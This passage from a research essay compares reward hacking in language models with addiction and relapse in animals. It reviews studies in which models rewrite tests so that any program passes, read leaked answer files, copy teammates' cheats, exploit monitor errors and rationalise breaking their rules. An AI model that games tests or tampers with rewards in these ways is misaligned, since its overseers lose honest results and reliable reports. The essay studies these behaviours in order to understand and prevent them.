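2. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After that they went back to rewriting the tests, this time in a way that no program could fail, and this soon dominated training.

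The average reward for each strategy explains the sequence. An honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3p on average, provided the code compiles, where p is the share of honest attempts that pass. Tampering earns 0.5 + 3h, where h is the share of tampering attempts that pass. Early on, h is close to zero and honest work earns slightly more. Once a model finds a rewrite that always passes, h is 1 and tampering earns more unless every honest attempt also passes.

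Wu and Tang suggest that the honest phase taught the models what a passing answer looks like, which improved their later exploits. They did not test this, and the models could have found the exploits by chance. At 256 answers per step, the models wrote about 3,800 answers in the honest phase. A working exploit that turned up once in 1,000 answers would have appeared about four times, and on a hard problem it would often have been the only answer in its group to pass.

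Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems to test whether the rebound happens because honest solutions rarely earn reward. Phi kept solving the problems honestly and never rebounded, but Llama, which solved fewer of them, still rebounded.

Wu and Tang then limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, with caps from 50 down to 10. In both models, lower caps shortened the honest phase and made the rebound start earlier. They conclude that the relative rewards of the two strategies drive the rebound. But the cap changes only how many honest successes the model learns from, not the score an honest answer receives, so it would not affect a learner that simply compared average scores. The result therefore suggests that the amount of practice at honest work matters too, much as a longer safe phase protected the simulated agents.

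Wu and Tang's remedy reduces the reward for tampering. They used pairs of sentences about matters other than coding to find a direction in the models' internal activity that separates taking an illegitimate shortcut from doing a job properly. During training, they measured each answer along this direction and reduced the reward of answers that scored above their group's average. (They write that they took the measurement at the end of the prompt, but they presumably mean the end of the answer, since all the answers in a group share the prompt.) The table compares the better of two versions of this method with a penalty from another language model acting as judge. "Tampering" is the share of test problems on which the trained model exploited its access, and "solved" is the share it solved without access.

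| Training | Phi: tampering | Phi: solved | Llama: tampering | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access, no remedy | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Access, judge's penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Access, reward reduced for shortcuts | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No access during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

The reduction worked only when it was strong enough. At half the strength used in the table, Phi still tampered on 84% of problems, probably because a successful exploit could still earn more than an honest program that failed. Under the formula, for an answer one standard deviation above its group's average, the weaker setting cuts the exploit's reward from 3.5 to 0.94, compared with 0.5 for the honest failure. The stronger setting cuts it to −1.6. Metoyer's penalty for tampering also worked only once it was high enough.

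### Easier problems

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, varied problem difficulty in a similar setting, using the model Qwen3-4B and ten runs per condition. On the hardest set, which the model initially solved 20% of the time, all ten runs without a monitor ended in tampering. On the easiest set, which it initially solved 49% of the time, six did. If difficulty made no difference, all four runs without tampering would fall in the easiest group about 4% of the time. Tampering also began 70 steps later on average with the easiest set, which is firmer evidence that difficulty matters.

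The group-based advantage described earlier explains much of the delay. Suppose one of 16 answers passes by tampering and the other 15 are honest.

| Honest answers that pass | Advantage of the tampering answer |
|---|---|
| 0 of 15 | 3.87 |
| 3 of 15 | 1.73 |
| 7 of 15 | 1.00 |
| 12 of 15 | 0.48 |
| 15 of 15 | 0 |

The second and third rows are close to the starting rates on the hardest and easiest sets. Easier problems roughly halve the reinforcement for a successful exploit, and the reinforcement keeps falling as the model gets better at honest work. But it stays positive as long as some honest answers fail, so this calculation alone predicts that the model will eventually tamper in every run.

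When Wong and colleagues doubled the length of training on the easy set, the amount of tampering changed little. The most likely reason is that models became less likely to try the exploit as they improved at honest work. These runs missed the strategy with the highest recorded reward, so incomplete exploration protected their honest behaviour. Although the runs in each condition differed mainly in the order of their training data, they split six to four, similar to the split among Ognibene and colleagues' agents.

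A monitor also doesn't need to be as accurate when the problems are easier. Suppose a monitor with random errors is right 90% of the time and deducts 3 points whenever it flags an answer. A tampering answer then earns 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns about 1.25, after deductions for false alarms, if the model solves 35% of its problems. With these rewards, honest attempts earn more on average whenever the model's success rate is more than twice the monitor's error rate. The model must therefore solve over 20% of its problems if the monitor is right 90% of the time, and over 60% if the monitor is right 70% of the time. Real monitors did worse because their errors were not random and the models learned to exploit them.

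Easier data did not always help. When Qwen3-4B wrote biographies and earned reward for adding factual claims, whether or not they were true, easier subjects slightly weakened the effect of a monitor that read the model's internal activity.

### Stuck in a gridworld

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, argue that capable models get stuck because they are good at finding the nearest reward. They turned small gridworlds into text and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them. Each game that tests for reward hacking has an observed reward, which the model learns from, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted.

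In Boat Race, the agent is meant to drive laps around a track, and it earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction. The trained models stepped back and forth over a single arrow. To stop this, Çağatan and Zhao tried an algorithm that credits individual steps instead of whole episodes, prompts to consider unexplored regions, and a longer history that included the model's repeated moves. They also tried an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying random. A low bonus changed nothing, and one ten times larger made the models produce incoherent text.

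In two of the games, the problem they call an exploration failure seems to have a different cause, judging by their own results. A larger model that drove nearly perfect laps without any training in the game had an observed reward of 24 and a hidden reward of 48. The trained models' loop earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Laps therefore earned hardly more than the loop in observed reward, which is what the models learned from. The paper lists a maximum observed reward of about 50, but they inferred this from the original benchmark, which had longer episodes.

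In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut that incurs a penalty only when a supervisor is present. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut yields more reward than the safe path, so a model that explored both would still take the shortcut.

Island Navigation is the clearest case of lock-in, but it involves no corrupted reward, because the observed and hidden rewards are identical in this game. The agent loses a point for each step and should walk to a goal without entering the water. Most of the models learned to head for the water, because drowning early loses fewer points than wandering about. Reaching the goal would have scored far higher, and one of the 14-billion-parameter runs learned to do it.

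The failure of the entropy bonus makes sense in a game like this. If reaching the goal takes ten unusual moves in a row, each with a probability of 5%, the model will make all ten about once in 10 trillion attempts. Doubling the probability of each move raises this to once in 10 billion, which is still far too rare. Çağatan and Zhao similarly point out that the model would need to commit to a different route, whereas the bonus only adds variety to individual tokens.

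### Scarcity or lock-in

Scarce alternatives are the only condition with direct experimental support in both addiction and reward tampering. Rats and people take less of a drug when something better is available, and AI models tamper less when they can earn more reward by doing the task as intended. But any learner that maximises reward would respond this way, so the similarity is weak evidence that addiction and tampering share an underlying fault.

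Most of the experiments on language models cannot separate reward maximisation from lock-in, because the exploit earns at least as much reward as honest success. In another of Wong and colleagues' tasks, a patient suggests a diagnosis that is right half the time. The model earns 1 for the correct diagnosis and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion. Wong and colleagues call constant agreement suboptimal, but it earns 0.75 on average, so honest answers earn more only if the model diagnoses more than about 75% of cases correctly.

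A better test would make honest work earn more reward than the exploit at some times and less at others. Suppose that a successful exploit earns a reward of 2, an honest pass 3.5 and an honest failure 0.5, so honest work earns more on average when the model solves over half its problems. Experimenters could start with problems that the model solves 80% of the time, switch to ones it solves 20% of the time until it tampers, and then bring back the easy problems. Honest work on the easy problems earns 2.9 on average, so a learner that maximises reward and keeps trying alternatives should return to honest work, while a locked-in learner should keep tampering for a reward of 2.

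If the model kept tampering, the experimenters could adapt the sampling trials from the saccharin experiment by adding a few honest answers to every group. If the model then returned to honest work, that would show it had kept tampering only because it had stopped trying the alternative. If it still tampered after many updates in which the honest answers scored higher, neither scarcity nor poor exploration would explain it, and a closer parallel with addiction would become plausible. By contrast, 22 of the 24 rats that had learned to prefer the cocaine lever gave up that preference once the other lever delivered saccharin.

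## Repetition, sensitisation and spread after the first success

If a model kept using an exploit after honest work had become more rewarding, and after it had sampled plenty of honest answers, the exploit would seem to have gained a pull beyond the reward it brings. One theory of addiction attributes such a pull to *sensitisation*, a lasting increase in the pull of a reward or its cues caused by earlier exposure. This is the opposite of tolerance, in which a drug's effect shrinks with use. Recent experiments have found that language models that exploit a task once usually do so again, and that they copy exploits from one another. Training on one exploit can also make others more common. These findings resemble sensitisation, but each has a simpler explanation.

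### Wanting without liking

In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) trace their theory to experiments in the 1980s. With repeated doses, amphetamine or cocaine made rats increasingly active and released more dopamine. This sensitisation lasted for months or years after the last dose. Most researchers then believed that dopamine produced pleasure. If so, sensitised users should enjoy the drug more and be able to take less of it, which does not describe addiction.

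Rats' facial expressions suggested another role for dopamine. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum no longer ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they still licked their lips when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives "wanting", the pull of a reward and its cues, rather than liking, the pleasure of receiving it. They use quotation marks because this kind of wanting need not be conscious. In one study, cocaine users kept pressing a button that delivered a very low dose of the drug while insisting that both available buttons delivered a placebo.

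According to the theory, repeated use sensitises the dopamine system of vulnerable people, so drug cues trigger stronger wanting even if liking stays the same or declines. The wanting comes in bursts, usually when the person encounters a cue, and can return long after withdrawal ends.

### A multiplier on what the animal has learned

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, put this idea into an equation. In temporal-difference learning, the value of a cue changes only with further experience. Their model adds a factor κ for the animal's current bodily state:

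pull of a cue = κr + γV(next state)

Here r is the reward that immediately follows the cue. (This κ is unrelated to the one in Dezfouli and colleagues' model.) When κ = 1, the pull equals the learned value. Hunger, a drug in the bloodstream or sensitisation can raise κ above 1, and satiety can lower it.

For example, suppose that one cue comes before a second, which comes just before a reward of 10, and that γ is 0.9.

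| State of the animal | Pull of the first cue | Pull of the second cue |
|---|---|---|
| Same as during learning (κ = 1) | 9 | 10 |
| Sensitised (κ = 2) | 9 | 20 |
| Sated (κ = 0.5) | 9 | 5 |

Sensitisation doubles the pull of the cue next to the reward but leaves that of the earlier cue unchanged, because κ does not multiply the stored value of the next state. The change is immediate and requires no new learning, so a sensitised person can want a drug intensely without expecting it to be any better than before. If a reward changes from bad to good, the model adds log κ instead of multiplying by κ, so a cue with a value of −1.3 rises to about +0.3 when κ is 5.

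Zhang and colleagues support the model with recordings from the ventral pallidum, a brain region that receives signals from the dopamine system's targets. Rats learned that one tone preceded sugar water and another preceded a solution three times as salty as seawater. The experimenters then used drugs to deplete the rats' salt overnight, a state the rats had never experienced. When the experimenters played the tones again without either solution, neurons that had previously responded only to the sugar tone fired just as strongly to the salt tone. A learner that relied on stored values would have had to taste the salt again before its response to the tone changed.

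Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a planner could have worked out that salt was now useful. They argue, however, that a planner should keep its goal between cues, whereas in related experiments rats' extra effort for sugar faded when the cue ended. In another experiment, rats were given repeated large doses of amphetamine and tested a month later. As the table predicts, their neurons responded relatively more to the second of two cues, and did so from the first time it was presented. This test depends on the assumption that the second cue motivates rats most.

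The model describes how a sensitised learner behaves, but it has no equation for how drug use raises κ and so sensitises the learner. To produce fixation, exposure to the corrupted reward would have to raise κ for that reward, and κ would have to stay high.

### Evidence in people

Drugs can sensitise dopamine release in people. In *On the relationship of first-episode psychosis to the amphetamine-sensitized state*, Weidenauer, Bauer and colleagues (2020) gave healthy volunteers three modest doses of amphetamine a few days apart. Another dose two to four weeks later released more dopamine than the first, up to 60% more in parts of the ventral striatum, and its effects felt stronger. In *Dopamine cross-sensitization between psychostimulant drugs and stress in healthy male volunteers*, eight men who had taken amphetamine later showed a larger dopamine response to stress across the striatum,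 while the response covered smaller areas in nine men who had taken a placebo.

More dopamine does not necessarily increase wanting. *Amphetamine Sensitization Alters Reward Processing in the Human Striatum and Amygdala* reports that repeated doses of amphetamine strengthened its subjective effects but did not make people respond faster for rewards in a gambling task. Patients with Parkinson's disease provide better evidence about wanting. Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of those taking medicines that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble or shop. Some patients take far more L-dopa, another dopamine medicine, than prescribed, although they don't like it more than other patients do.

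A study that tested 190 young drinkers repeatedly over ten years gives less clear support for the split between wanting and liking. Robinson and Berridge cite it as showing that wanting increased in people who developed alcohol use disorder while liking stayed high and stable. *Subjective Responses to Alcohol*, the study's report, says that both wanting and stimulation increased among those with the most symptoms. UChicago Medicine's *Increase in pleasurable effects of alcohol over time* describes the change as an increase in pleasure. Whether wanting and liking separated therefore depends partly on whether feeling stimulated counts as liking.

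The theory also has to explain why many brain scans, including those that Volkow et al. review, show weaker dopamine responses in addicted people. Robinson and Berridge reply that a laboratory without drug cues suppresses the sensitised response, but that it appears when cocaine users prepare the drug with their usual equipment. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its defenders can attribute a weak response to the setting. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats cue-triggered wanting as one part of addiction, alongside habit and relief from distress.

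### Ten games with a memory

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, call reward hacking "addictive". They planted exploits, such as a file containing the answer, in text-based games and a simulated file system, so that a program could detect every time a language model used one. Reading the answer is reward hacking but not reward tampering, because it leaves the reward channel unchanged.

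The evidence for this claim comes from Wordle, in which a player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word. Three models (GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each played 20 series of ten games and remembered the earlier games in a series. They often played several games before first hacking the game by opening the answer file. After that they almost always opened it again, so they hacked at a much higher rate after an earlier hack than they did overall. Two other models never opened the file.

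In single games, most models hacked more often as the task got harder, such as when they had two guesses instead of six. This fits the earlier finding that exploits are more attractive when honest success is rare. But that effect came from training, and the models' weights never changed in these games. The models may have judged from the game that they were unlikely to win honestly, or searched the files more when they were stuck.

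All five models tested hacked less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and less still when it explicitly forbade hacking, but the exploits did not disappear. Threatening to replace a model that lost made little difference overall, though Claude and Gemini hacked less under more pressure.

### What the first exploit changes

A higher rate of cheating after the first exploit does not show that using the exploit changed the model's disposition, because the model may only have learned where the answer file is. Suppose it finds the file in 15% of games before its first success and knows the location in every game afterwards. If it opens the file in 95% of the games in which it knows the location, it cheats in about 14% of games before its first success and 95% afterwards, though its disposition did not change.

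Stable differences between runs can create the same pattern. If half the runs never cheat and the other half cheat in 90% of games, the overall cheating rate is 45%, but the rate after an earlier cheat is 90%. Even runs of the same model can differ this way, because a chance decision to play fair in the first game of one run might stay in its memory.

In another experiment, Roth and colleagues found evidence that knowing the answer file's location matters a great deal. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file every time when the prompt told them where it was and never when they had to look for it, though the prompt may also have seemed to give permission. In one published reasoning trace, Gemini refers to using a decrypted file in the previous game and checks whether the same approach will work again. The researchers take repetition as a sign that the models exploit the game deliberately,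 which is reasonable, but a player can deliberately reuse a known trick without craving it.

A controlled experiment could separate these explanations by copying a run before the model finds any exploit, then adding a different memory to each copy. Because the copies come from the same run, differences between runs could not affect the comparison.

| Copy | What the experimenters add to its memory | Exploit in the next game |
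|---|---|---|
| A | It read the answer file and won | Same file, same place |
| B | It saw where the file was but did not open it | Same file, same place |
| C | It read the answer file and won | A new exploit that it has to find |
| D | It learned that such games can contain leaked answers | A new exploit that it has to find |

If knowledge explains the repetition, A and B should cheat equally often, and so should C and D. If success makes the model more disposed to cheat, A should cheat more than B, and C more than D. The parallel with sensitisation would be closer if these differences also grew with the number of earlier successes.

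Even then, erasing the memory of the earlier games would return every copy to its original rate, because the weights would not have changed. In the sensitised rats, by contrast, the change was in the brain and lasted through a month without the drug.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems. One visible test in each problem expected a wrong answer, so a correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. The experiments included 20,111 agents from six models, about 16,000 of them running GPT-5.6-luna. None of the models received further training.

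Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, with each program automatically labelled as accepted or rejected. The table gives results for GPT-5.6-luna from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| The problem and a sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A record with only honest work | 4% |
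| A record with a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |

Knowing how to cheat explains part of the effect. When Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without naming its source, the number that cheated rose from 4 to 12 out of 60. Apparent permission seems to matter more. The sentence about acceptance did not explain how to cheat, yet it raised cheating from 6% to 44%. The note about the audit reduced copying even though the code remained visible. Disapproval did not remove the effect. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw one of these cheats in the record still cheated.

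Two of the experiments come close to the controls that the Wordle study lacked. In one, agents saw the same accepted cheat as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 copied it from a teammate, but only 72 of 84 repeated it when it appeared to be their own. If an agent's own history of cheating had an added effect, the second group should have cheated at least as often as the first. However, these agents had only read that they had cheated before.

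The other experiment gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. They could not copy the old code, so something more general had carried over, perhaps the method or the impression that cheating was allowed. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect depended on the conversation.

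Vaid also planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% over three further rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so a planted cheater does not always lead others to cheat. The spread also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

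The closest parallel in drug use is how people start. Friends can supply a drug and make its use seem acceptable, much as the shared record supplied working code and a label of approval. Robinson and Berridge list fitting in socially among the reasons people take drugs, and they think such reasons fully explain drug use in many people who never become sensitised. In their theory, sensitisation explains why some people keep wanting the drug later, whoever they are with. Vaid instead compares the agents with people who break rules after seeing others do so, which is a better match because it requires no lasting change in the individual.

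### Training that carries over

Training leaves a lasting change in a model, unlike a conversation. Models that learned to cheat in *Countdown-Code* (2026) also cheated on two other sets of programming problems, though less often on the harder one. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports transfer between less similar tasks. Training a model to exploit coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it to be sycophantic raised its rate of exploiting coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%.

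Transfer like this could make each new exploit easier to learn, which from outside would look like sensitisation. Suppose the model trained on sycophancy then entered GRPO training on code, with eight answers per problem. If 4.2% of answers were exploits, about 29% of groups would contain at least one for training to reinforce. At 28.3%, about 93% would. The second exploit would therefore spread sooner, but only because the model tried it more often at the start, without the reward having any stronger effect on the model.

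Training a model to have a good character does not reliably prevent it from learning an exploit. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution that included a rule against gaming evaluations. They then trained both the resulting models and the original on coding tasks that rewarded such gaming. On new coding problems with impossible tests, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The models with character training also learned to cheat. Continuing to reward adherence to the constitution in about a quarter of the training did not reduce the cheating, perhaps because those examples were single questions rather than long coding tasks.

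The cheating spread more to similar tasks than to different ones. In the original model, it rose only slightly on another type of coding task and on short writing tasks with obviously flawed scoring, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful". Ordinary generalisation would produce this pattern, since training should affect similar tasks most. After both had learned to cheat at coding, the models with character training still cheated about half as often as the original on the writing tasks.

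In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with character training reached 60% in the same number of steps and had nearly caught up after 120. Before 92% of their harmful answers, these models reasoned that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. Their reasoning resembles that of a person rationalising a relapse, but the reward had taught these models a behaviour that their earlier training forbade, and the excuses may have served to reconcile the two.

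Some side effects may not come from rewarding misconduct. One of the character-trained models lied more after learning to cheat at coding, but it also lied more after training on bug-fixing tasks that nobody had deliberately made exploitable. These results come from a single small model, and Khursheed and colleagues ran its character training only once for each version of the constitution.

### What sensitisation would require

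Language models reproduce one feature of Zhang and colleagues' equation, in that a change in their current situation can immediately alter a learned behaviour. The sentence about accepted code had this effect without changing the weights. But in the experiments by Vaid and by Roth and colleagues, the effect depended on the model's context, so it was in-context learning. In the training experiments the change lasts, but a policy that generalises from rewarded answers to similar tasks would behave the same way.

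True sensitisation would mean that continued exposure strengthened the pull of an exploit even after the model had fully learned it. Standard GRPO cannot produce this effect. Each further dose of cocaine can still change a rat's brain, but the reward in GRPO produces no further updates once every answer uses the exploit and earns the same score.

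## Extinction and relapse in animals and formal models

An exploit that never became any more attractive to an agent could still be a lasting problem if it came back after developers had trained it away. Animals that have learned to work for a drug often start again long after they have stopped, although basic temporal-difference learning predicts that they will not.

### Extinction as unlearning

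*Extinction* is the decline of a learned response when it no longer brings reward. In temporal-difference learning, it is learning in reverse. Suppose a rat values pressing a lever at 10 and the learning rate is 0.1. The value falls to 9 after one unrewarded press and to about 0.1 after 43 presses.

The learner keeps no other record of the lever, so it is now almost identical to one that has never had a reward. A change of room or a month's rest should not make it start pressing again. If the reward returns, the learner should need 22 rewarded presses to bring the value up to 9, the same number as the first time. Pisupati, Langdon and colleagues (2024), in *The utility of a latent-cause framework for understanding addiction phenomena*, name this symmetry between learning and unlearning as a main reason such models fail to capture relapse.

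### How extinguished responses return

*Renewal* is the return of an extinguished response outside the context where it was extinguished. *Renewal and reacquisition of substance-associated relapse* (Rodríguez-Lausell, Goold and colleagues, 2026) covers 114 studies, mostly of rats and mice. In the usual ABA design, a rat learns to press a lever for a drug in box A, then stops pressing in box B, where the lever delivers nothing. The rat starts pressing again when the experimenters return it to box A. Rats trained on heroin do this even without the lights or sounds that used to accompany each dose. With alcohol, returning to box A revives the response more than moving to an unfamiliar box does, so the original box has an effect beyond that of leaving box B.

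*Reinstatement* is the return of a response after a free sample of the outcome. Olds's rat started pressing again after a single shock that it had not pressed for. A free dose of a drug has the same effect, and stress can too. Some of the clearest measurements come from fear conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal predicts an electric shock. In *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2013), rats that had learned to fear a tone heard it repeatedly without shocks until they froze for only 13% of its duration. They then received two shocks without the tone. The next day, they froze for 54% of the tone's duration.

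*Spontaneous recovery* is the return of an extinguished response with the passage of time alone. In a second experiment in the same study, freezing rose from 24% at the end of extinction to 28% a month later, a change small enough to be noise. Responses usually recover only in part. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* interprets this as a sign that extinction somewhat weakens the original memory as well as adding a new one.

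*Savings*, or rapid reacquisition, is faster relearning of something that appears to have been lost. Rodríguez-Lausell and colleagues describe an experiment in which only some of the rats that had learned to press for alcohol went through extinction training. When alcohol became available again, the extinguished rats pressed less at the start of the session, but the two groups' totals were similar. The experimenters also raised the number of presses required for each drink until the rats gave up. The extinguished rats gave up sooner, but both groups worked harder than they had when they first learned. In a later study, a signal that had accompanied extinction reduced renewal but not reacquisition. Reminding an animal of its treatment may therefore help when it returns to an old setting but not once it gets the drug.

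*Incubation of craving* is a rise in drug seeking during abstinence. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* cites a 2001 experiment by Grimm and co-workers in which rats' drug seeking increased over time although no drug remained in their bodies. The rats described earlier also pressed more after 15 days without access than after one. The homeostatic model of cocaine use would instead predict a fall in drug seeking, because its set point falls back during abstinence.

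Most of these effects also occur without drugs. Rats trained to work for sugar show renewal too, although their sugar seeking fades over repeated tests, while alcohol seeking stays stable. The basic mechanism is probably a general feature of learning, and drugs may make its effects last longer. The effects also involve different brain mechanisms. Switching off the shell of the nucleus accumbens reduces renewal of cocaine, heroin and alcohol seeking, but leaves responses to a free dose or a drug cue intact.

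### A second situation instead of a lower value

In *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007), Redish and co-authors added a process that recognises situations to temporal-difference learning. The learner sorts cues into situations and learns a separate value for each action in each situation. When an expected reward repeatedly fails to arrive, the learner treats this as a sign that the situation has changed and creates a new one. Later prediction errors lower the values in the new situation and leave the old situation's values unchanged.

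The table follows the lever example through the ABA design. Two details are illustrative assumptions: the learner creates the new situation after three unrewarded presses, and it starts that situation with a copy of the current value.

| Stage | Ordinary learner | Old situation | New situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of rewarded presses in A | 10 | 10 | none |
| After 3 unrewarded presses in B | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
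| After 43 unrewarded presses in B | 0.1 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| Return to A | 0.1 | 7.3, now in use | 0.1 |

Both learners stop pressing in B at the same rate, so their behaviour during extinction doesn't distinguish them. In A, the second learner recognises the old situation and acts on a value of 7.3. If presses are rewarded again, it needs 10 to reach a value of 9, while the ordinary learner needs 22. The model therefore produces both renewal and savings from one assumption.

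The learner can also use the time since its last reward as a cue. According to Gershman and colleagues' 2013 paper, this lets Redish's model explain why animals rewarded on only some trials take longer to stop responding once rewards end. These animals treat a run of unrewarded trials as part of the old situation. The same sorting into situations misleads the slot-machine player described earlier.

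A learner can show renewal without representing training and extinction as separate situations. Suppose a simpler learner adds a value for the lever to a value for the box. After training in box A, each is worth 5. In box B the lever still predicts 5, but no reward comes, so the values of the lever and the new box fall equally until they sum to zero, with the lever at 2.5 and box B at −2.5. Back in A, the sum is 7.5 and the rat presses. The lever lost only half its value because box B took on a negative one. But if the whole experiment takes place in A, both values fall to zero, and neither a rest nor a free dose can bring the response back without further learning. Recovery in an unchanged box is therefore better evidence than renewal that the old memory survived.

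Rajagopal and Polk (2024), in *A Neurally Constrained Computational Model of Context-Dependent Fear Extinction Recall and Relapse*, also explain relapse without inferred situations. In their model, a fear association with a cue is permanent, and extinction builds a competing safety association that depends on the context and fades with time. Fear returns in a new place because the new context doesn't activate the safety association, and after a delay because that association has decayed. Pairing the cue with a reward should work better than merely omitting the shock, because it gives the cue itself a positive association. They have simulated this prediction but not tested it.

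### Latent causes

Redish's model does not specify how much has to change before a learner should create a new situation. Latent-cause models treat this question as statistical inference. A *latent cause* is a hidden condition that the learner supposes is producing its observations, such as "the experimenter is giving shocks today". Gershman, Monfils and colleagues (2017) assume in *The computational nature of memory modification* that the learner prefers a small number of causes and expects each to persist for a while.

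Before it observes the outcome of a trial, the learner gives each known cause a weight equal to the sum of 1/(time elapsed) over the earlier trials it assigned to that cause. A new cause gets a small fixed weight. If training took place on day 0 and extinction on day 1, with one trial each, and we ignore new causes, the weights on day 2 are 1/2 and 1, so the training cause has a probability of one third. On day 31 the weights are 1/31 and 1/30, and the probability is 49%. If the training cause predicts a reward of 10 and the extinction cause predicts none, the expected reward rises from 3.3 to 4.9 with no further trials, which is spontaneous recovery. Recovery can never be complete with equal amounts of training and extinction, and Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that a few reports of complete recovery contradict the theory.

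Incubation is harder for this model to explain. In many incubation experiments, the rats have no extinction training and simply go without the drug. The only old cause is then the training cause, and its weight shrinks over time relative to that of a new cause, so responding should decline. To explain incubation, Pisupati and colleagues also assume that abstinence creates its own cause, which the person expects to end. The longer this cause has lasted, the more likely the old cause seems to return, so craving grows. They illustrate this with a simulation but do not fit it to data. They also warn that studies measure craving by self-report in people but by unrewarded presses in rats.

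In their version, a latent cause could be a mood, a stressful period or a person's idea of an addicted self, as well as a room or cue. People who tend to see things in black and white would separate good and bad experiences of a drug more sharply, which would protect the good ones from correction. This could help explain why people with similar histories relapse at different rates, but a theory that allows almost anything to be a cause is hard to refute.

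### Why gradual extinction should work better

A prediction error has two effects in the 2017 model. It tells the learner to adjust an association, and it is evidence that another cause is at work. The adjustment to the old association is

change = learning rate × P(old cause) × prediction error

where P(old cause) is the probability, after the outcome, that the old cause produced it. In the following example, the old cause predicts 10 and a new one predicts 0. The learner starts 90% sure that the old cause is active, and outcomes vary around each prediction with a standard deviation of 3. The learning rate is 0.1.

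| Outcome | Size of error | P(old cause) | Reduction in the old prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | over 99% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 7 | 49% | 0.35 |
| 0 | 10 | 3% | 0.03 |

Prediction errors of intermediate size weaken the original memory most. The learner changes its prediction little after a small error, and after a very large one it infers that the situation has changed and leaves the old prediction nearly intact. The model therefore predicts that reducing an outcome gradually prevents relapse better than stopping it abruptly.

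Gershman and colleagues tested this in 2013 with three groups of rats that had learned to fear a tone. The next day, every rat heard the tone 24 times. The standard group received no shocks. The gradual group received five shocks at decreasing frequency, on trials 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. A third group received five at increasing frequency, on trials 1, 6, 10, 13 and 15. The figures are the percentage of the tone during which the rats froze, in two separate experiments.

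| Extinction | End of extinction | 30 days later | End of extinction | After two free shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | 28 | 13 | 54 |
| Gradual | 30 | 22 | 26 | 32 |
| Reversed | 27 | 34 | 23 | 56 |

The comparison between the gradual and reversed groups is the most informative, because both had five shocks and reached similar levels of freezing. Two free shocks then raised freezing by 6 points in the gradual group and 33 in the reversed group. The differences in the month-long test were smaller, so it gives weaker support. A day after extinction, the gradual and reversed groups both froze more than the standard group, as if they had learned less, and the theory does not obviously explain why fear in the gradual group then fell over the following month. *Corrigendum* (Gershman, Jones and colleagues, 2021) removed a rat with no data for the month-long test. This correction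 showed the size of the next-day increase and left the main result intact.

Kennedy, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction error determines how memories are organized in the brain*, weakened the shocks instead of spacing them out. Their rats learned to fear a tone paired with a 0.8-milliamp shock. Over the next three days, one group heard the tone with shocks of 0.4, 0.2 and then 0.1 milliamps, while another heard the tone alone. All the rats then heard the tone without shocks. Two weeks later, the gradual group froze less than the other. In a repeat, the difference after two weeks was not significant, but a single reminder shock revived fear less in the gradual group. With only eight rats per group, an inconsistent result is unsurprising. A third experiment used the same weak shocks in scrambled order, and they conclude from it that the steady decline produces the benefit.

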